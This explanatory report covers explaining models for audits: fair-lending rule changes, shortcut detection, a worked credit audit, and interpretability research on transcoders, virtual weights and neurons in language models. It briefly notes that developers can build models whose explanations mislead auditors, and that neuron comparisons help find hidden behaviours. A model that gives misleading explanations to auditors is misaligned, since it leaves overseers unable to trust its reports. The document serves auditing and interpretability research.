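In the US, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B effective July 21, 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains. Under that test, a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on the basis of protected traits.

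An importance score cannot establish intent. If a model relies heavily on a feature with no apparent business purpose, that may justify further questions, but the auditor also needs records of who added the feature and why.

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognise claims based on effects. Lenders can still analyse proxies and monitor results by group, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The new rule may not last. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes a civil rights group's challenge as the second against the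 rule.

### Does the model use a shortcut?

A shortcut is a clue that works in the training data but not in general, such as the photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described the search that identified this shortcut in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

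1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group maps that highlight similar areas.
4. Have a person look at each group and work out what the images have in common.

They applied it to an older type of image classifier trained on a public collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text naming a photo archive. The clusters suggested several strategies for recognising horses. The classifier responded to a horse and rider in some images, to the source tag in others, and to surroundings such as wooden hurdles in still others. Averaging all the maps would have mixed these strategies together.

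Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion by editing pictures. A horse picture was no longer classified as a horse when they removed the tag, and a car picture was classified as a horse when they added it. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the maps. Test accuracy hadn't revealed the problem because the test images came from the same collection as the training images and had the same tags.

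This success depended on the tag being visible, recognisable to a person as irrelevant, and in similar places in many images, which helps when grouping maps by location. A faint blur over the whole image would have none of these advantages.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested attributions by deliberately adding faults to image classifiers. In one experiment, birds always appeared against one kind of background and dogs against another, so a model could tell them apart without looking at the animal. Several attribution methods highlighted the background and so revealed the fault. They were much less useful for finding mislabeled training images.

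Adebayo and colleagues also showed 54 people a dog breed classifier's predictions with attribution maps and asked whether the classifier was ready to sell. The participants mostly failed to identify faulty models from the maps and relied on whether the predictions were right, so reviewers may miss evidence of a shortcut even when a map contains it.

The background experiment tells the analyst where to look, but auditors often don't know what they are looking for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), by Adebayo and another group of colleagues, addressed this problem. They trained models on medical X-rays and photographs of dogs, with an artificial clue added to one class. The clue was a small text tag, a stripe or a blur. They asked three questions:

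| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Can the method find a clue that the analyst already suspects? | The map for an image with the clue, and the clue's true location |
| Would the method raise suspicion if the analyst had only normal images? | Maps of normal images from a model trained with the clue and one trained without it |
| Does the method raise false alarms? | Maps of images with the clue from the same two models |

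Some methods could find a visible clue when the analyst already knew about it, but none was effective when the clue was unknown. Blur was especially hard to detect. Attribution maps also highlighted clues for models that didn't rely on them, much as in the 2026 watermark experiment with cats and dogs.

Attributions are therefore more useful for suggesting possible shortcuts than for showing whether a model uses them. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a tag should add the tag to some images, remove it from others and measure how the predictions change. A more promising way to look for unknown shortcuts is to test the model on data from a different source, such as another hospital, and investigate where accuracy falls.

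Parameters can occasionally reveal a shortcut without any test images, as they did for the lipstick detector that relied on people's eyes. That worked because the photographs were aligned, so the eyes were always in about the same place and the same weights applied to them. For tabular data, the auditor can read the column names and notice, for example, a large coefficient on a hospital's identification number, which is suspicious in a model meant to diagnose patients from their symptoms.

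### A worked credit audit

Suppose the lender has added a third term to its formula:

score = 400 + 2 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 6 × years of credit history − 20 if the applicant lives in a listed district

A quarter of applicants live in a listed district, and the pass mark is 580. The applicant with an income of $45,000 and 10 years of history lives in one of these districts, so her score is 530. A regulator asks whether the model uses applicants' sex, why the lender refused her, and whether the districts are a proxy for ethnic origin.

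A developer can build a model whose explanations mislead an auditor, so the auditor should calculate the explanation scores independently on the model the lender uses. The auditor first runs past applications through the model file to confirm that it reproduces the scores in the lender's records.

The formula has no term for sex. If the processing code also doesn't use sex to fill in or alter any input, the auditor can report that an applicant's recorded sex can't affect the score. This finding doesn't cover inputs related to sex, such as income, or decisions that staff make after seeing the score.

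For the refusal, the auditor computes each factor's contribution under both of the comparisons in the CFPB's commentary. Suppose that applicants who barely pass have an average income of $48,000 and 15 years of history, and that 20% of them live in a listed district:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who barely pass |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −30 | −6 |
| Credit history | −12 | −30 |
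| District | −15 | −16 |
| Total | −57 | −52 |

The totals match the differences between her score and the two group averages, 587 and 582. Comparing them is a quick check for errors. The auditor should also check whether the comparison group is large enough. If it contains 200 people who barely pass, and their incomes and credit histories vary as much as those of all applicants, the typical error is about 2 points for credit history, 3.5 for income and less than 1 for the district. The order in the right-hand column is therefore reliable.

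The main reason still depends on the comparison. All three factors lowered her score under both comparisons, so the lender can list all three and stay within the suggested limit of four. A notice that mentioned only income and credit history would leave out the district, which ranks second in both columns.

The auditor runs the formula again to find what would have changed the decision. An income of $70,000 would have brought her to 580, with everything else the same. So would 15 years of history and an address outside the listed districts. A higher income alone would have been enough, even though income is the smallest of the three reasons when she is compared with people who barely pass.

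For the question about ethnic origin, suppose that 70% of applicants belong to group A and 30% to group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Part of the gap between groups | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $63,000 | $53,000 | 20 | about 40 |
| Average credit history | 12.3 years | 11.3 years | 6 | about 24 |
| Share in a listed district | 10% | 60% | 10 | 7.5 |

The average score is 36 points higher in group A. The district term has by far the lowest overall importance, about a tenth of the total, but it accounts for 28% of the gap. An auditor who looked only at a global ranking would probably have ignored the district term.

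The auditor next checks whether the district predicts repayment among people of the same group with similar incomes and credit histories. If it doesn't, that supports the suspicion that the district is a proxy. The auditor also retrains the model without the district. Suppose that accuracy hardly changes and the coefficient of income rises from 2 to 2.2. The gap then falls to 2.2 × 10 + 6 × 1 = 28 points. Deleting the district term without retraining would give 26, but in the retrained model income replaces some of the district's contribution. Repeating the retraining on resampled data shows how much these figures vary.

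The auditor should report the 10 points, the results of both checks and any uncertainty about who belongs to which group, but shouldn't conclude from these numbers alone that the lender intended to discriminate. To investigate intent, the auditor should ask for the documents that explain how the lender chose the districts. If the loans are mortgages, the effect may matter under the Fair Housing Act whatever the lender intended.

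If the lender used boosted trees instead of a formula, the auditor would list every feature used in a split, compute interventional TreeSHAP values with the same two comparison groups, and add up the values of related columns. To find the effect of a higher income, the auditor would have to rerun the model with that income. The report should name the model version, the output being explained, the SHAP version and the background data, so that another auditor can reproduce the numbers. If the lender retrains its model every month, the auditor should repeat the calculation on several retrained models and report how often the applicant's main reasons change.

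## Does the same choice arise inside large language models?

The coefficient of income is informative because income always enters the lender's formula in the same place, with the same effect. Words in a language model have no such fixed role. A transformer has weights for each token, and multiplying them directly by the output weights shows which next tokens a word makes more likely on its own, such as "York" after "New". But this can't show what "not" does in a film review, because that depends on the surrounding words, which attention combines differently in every text. Local attributions such as AttnLRP show which words mattered for one prediction, but not how the model used them.

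Researchers face the same choice when they study the connections between a model's internal parts. A connection's weight is the same for every text, but its contribution depends on the text.

### Features and transcoders

Neurons are the obvious parts to connect. They are the hidden units of the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which alternate with the attention layers. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons that it also uses for other concepts.

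Researchers therefore use a second network to find cleaner internal features, as the sparse autoencoder did in the GPT-2 comparison of probe weights and SHAP values. Another such network, a transcoder, predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using many features of which only a few are active at a time.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it is active. For each token, the residual stream is a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

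In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for a small 18-layer model. Each transcoder feature can add to the outputs of several layers, which shortens the chains of features a person has to follow. When the small model's largest transcoder replaced its MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. The test used prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

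### Tracing one prompt

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

This has the same form as the lender's coefficient times the applicant's income. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth.

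For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of paths that estimates the size of the sum and another that finds its last digit. In the second set, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 contributes to features for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit but kept the right tens digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

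They also switched off features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and the real model, the results diverged over many layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long ones.

Like the 2022 version of LRP, the graphs can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the right year.

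Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, although these can be part of the reason for an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people switch off "can't answer" features. This helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph for that question doesn't show the "can't answer" features because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

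The transcoder also misses some of the computation, which appears in the graph as unexplained error nodes. For a garbled malware request, almost all the nodes for the request's words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

### Virtual weights and interference

A virtual weight describes the connection between two features for all prompts at once. It measures how far the direction in which feature s writes matches the direction that feature t reads:

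V(s,t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s) · (encoder vector of t)

The sum covers the layers from the layer of s up to, but not including, the layer of t. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A virtual weight, like Olden's connection weights, comes from multiplying parameters along a path. In an attribution graph, the direct contribution of s to t is the activation of s times V(s,t), and attention may carry further contributions.

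The main problem with virtual weights is interference. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. A chess feature adds (1, 0), and a feature that promotes the names of games reads (1, 0), so the virtual weight between them is 1. A tax law feature adds (0.6, 0.8). Its virtual weight to the game feature is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, although tax law has nothing to do with games. Two numbers allow only two directions at right angles, so any third direction overlaps with at least one of them. If the game feature needs an input of 0.8 to become active, the tax law feature can't activate it alone, and the tax law and game features may never be active together.

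Real models have the same problem on a larger scale, because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a game-name feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues use a score called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which takes into account how often two features are active together:

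TWERA(s,t) = V(s,t) × average of (activation of s × activation of t) / average activation of t

The fraction is the average activation of s, with more weight on the texts where t is more active. A simpler version, ERA, counts every text in which t is active, however weakly. Ameisen and colleagues prefer TWERA because weak activations often have no clear meaning.

The table gives invented values for four features that connect to the game feature:

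| Source feature | Virtual weight | Its weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tax law | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| English text | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| Recipes, which switch the game feature off | −2 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes tax law. In the 18-layer model, it also filtered out many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for the sport Ultimate frisbee. But the last two rows show its faults. A connection with a tiny virtual weight can get the highest score if its source is very active, even if that source is active in almost every English text and has little to do with games. A feature that reliably switches the target off gets a score of zero, because the two are never active together. Attribution graphs also miss such features.

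TWERA also lacks the main advantage of a parameter-based score, because it is roughly an average of many local contributions and so changes with the texts it is computed on. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) criticises it for this reason.

Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features that are active in a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active in at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both connected to features for answers that end in 5.

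### A model small enough to check every weight

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied interference in a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

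The parameter count grows so much because every input-output pair gets its own weight. The model has 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 possible outputs, so the direct connections alone need about 21 million weights. The original model has far fewer parameters because all these connections share a residual stream of 256 numbers, but this sharing also causes interference.

For example, to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make predictions worse. An analyst who ranked the connections by size would put it first.

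Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, measured in nats.

For a weight w that leads straight to an output, the effectiveness is

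½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability of the output token. Suppose one weight from a token has a size of 3 and leads to an output with a probability of 0.0001, while another has a size of 1 and leads to an output with a probability of 0.3. When the source has a strength of 1, their scores are 0.00045 and 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 200 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a token that other parts of the model have already ruled out.

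The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Ranking by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations. But the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and led to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters.

Effectiveness can also detect inhibition, which TWERA misses. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, whose effects mostly cancel out. Its most effective weights include negative ones from other kinds of blank space. Attention sends the feature a similar signal for line breaks and other blank space, and the negative weights stop it from responding to the other blank space.

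Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights from the whole model:

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level.

However, removing 70% still leaves about 99 million weights, 34 times as many as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, about the size of the original model, predictions became much worse. They also measured how much each of 7,765 randomly chosen weights helped. On average, 47.6% helped, 12.7% had no effect and the rest did harm. Most of the helpful weights helped only slightly, and 2.4% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total help. That share of the full set would be about 8 million weights,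 although removing many weights together may have effects that single removals don't show.

Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score would do little to simplify this model, and that researchers need better units than these tokens and features. The experiment covers only one tiny model, and measuring helpfulness took a lot of computation even there. But it shows directly that a trained transformer can contain large weights that only do harm.

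### Comparing fixed weights with a prompt

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use virtual weights to describe features without running the model on a large collection of texts. Their method, WeightLens, has three steps:

1. Find the tokens and earlier features whose weights to the feature are unusually large.
2. Take those tokens, and the tokens that describe those earlier features, as candidates.
3. Run each candidate through the model by itself and keep it only if it activates the feature.

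Interference makes the third step necessary. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the largest direct weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it.

For the prompt "The team completed all", the attribution graph is more informative. The largest contribution to the feature, 8.91, comes from the token "all", and the second largest, 8.03, comes from an earlier feature for "all". The connections to that earlier feature and to another feature in the graph also stand out in the fixed weights. Here the fixed weights were useful for finding connections between features but not connections from tokens. This is only one feature and one prompt, so it doesn't show how often the two methods agree.

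WeightLens found descriptions that passed the third step for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Many of the others respond to a word only in certain contexts, so no single token can activate them. For one feature that responds to code for drawing graphs, WeightLens used the weights to identify the tokens "plots" and "plotted", but neither activated the feature by itself, so the test rejected a connection that seems relevant. For such features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method that traces what activated the feature in many real texts.

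### Simpler weights

Parameter decomposition looks for better units in the parameters themselves. It writes a model's parameters as a sum of components, searching for simple ones of which only a few matter for any one input. Turner and colleagues describe several versions of the method and expect similar interference between the components. Researchers have extended one version to GPT-2. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, raise a different doubt, that the components may reflect what the search optimizes for rather than how the model works.

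Another approach is to train a model so that nearly all its weights are zero, as Gao and colleagues did with transformers in 2025. Such a model has fewer connections to explain but is less capable. Drori repeated the method in 2026 and found that the small circuits it isolates can misrepresent what the model computes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether anyone can describe when a single nonzero weight matters. They removed the weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 simple rules for these places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%. It also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. The table shows how many weights had a rule that passed:

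| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The new samples matter because many rules for the ordinary models fitted only the text they were drawn from. The rules can refer only to nearby words, so the test misses weights with a more abstract role. The choice of language model also changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

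### Are single neurons readable after all?

Transcoders are necessary only if neurons are too confusing to study directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are not. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. The essay calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and defines a single job.

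Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret old examples. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that neurons mix unrelated concepts. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

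Other work supports parts of the argument. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly between neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of one Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

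It is less clear whether this makes large models easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool "John the Ripper" and a Gospel written by John, and in both cases it adds "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure describes single cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%,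 which describes a neuron's role across many texts.

If these findings hold, researchers could often trace the model itself instead of a transcoder that imitates it. They would then not have to account for the transcoder's errors or question whether it works in the same way as the model. Auditors could also compare the same neuron before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such comparisons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

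Readable neurons wouldn't remove interference, however. Interference occurs even between tokens, whose meanings are clear, as the weight from "IN" to "utions" shows. Neurons also share the residual stream, so a large virtual weight between two well-understood neurons may have no effect on any real text. A researcher would have to run the model to check, and would still need a separate explanation of why the model attends to some words and not others.
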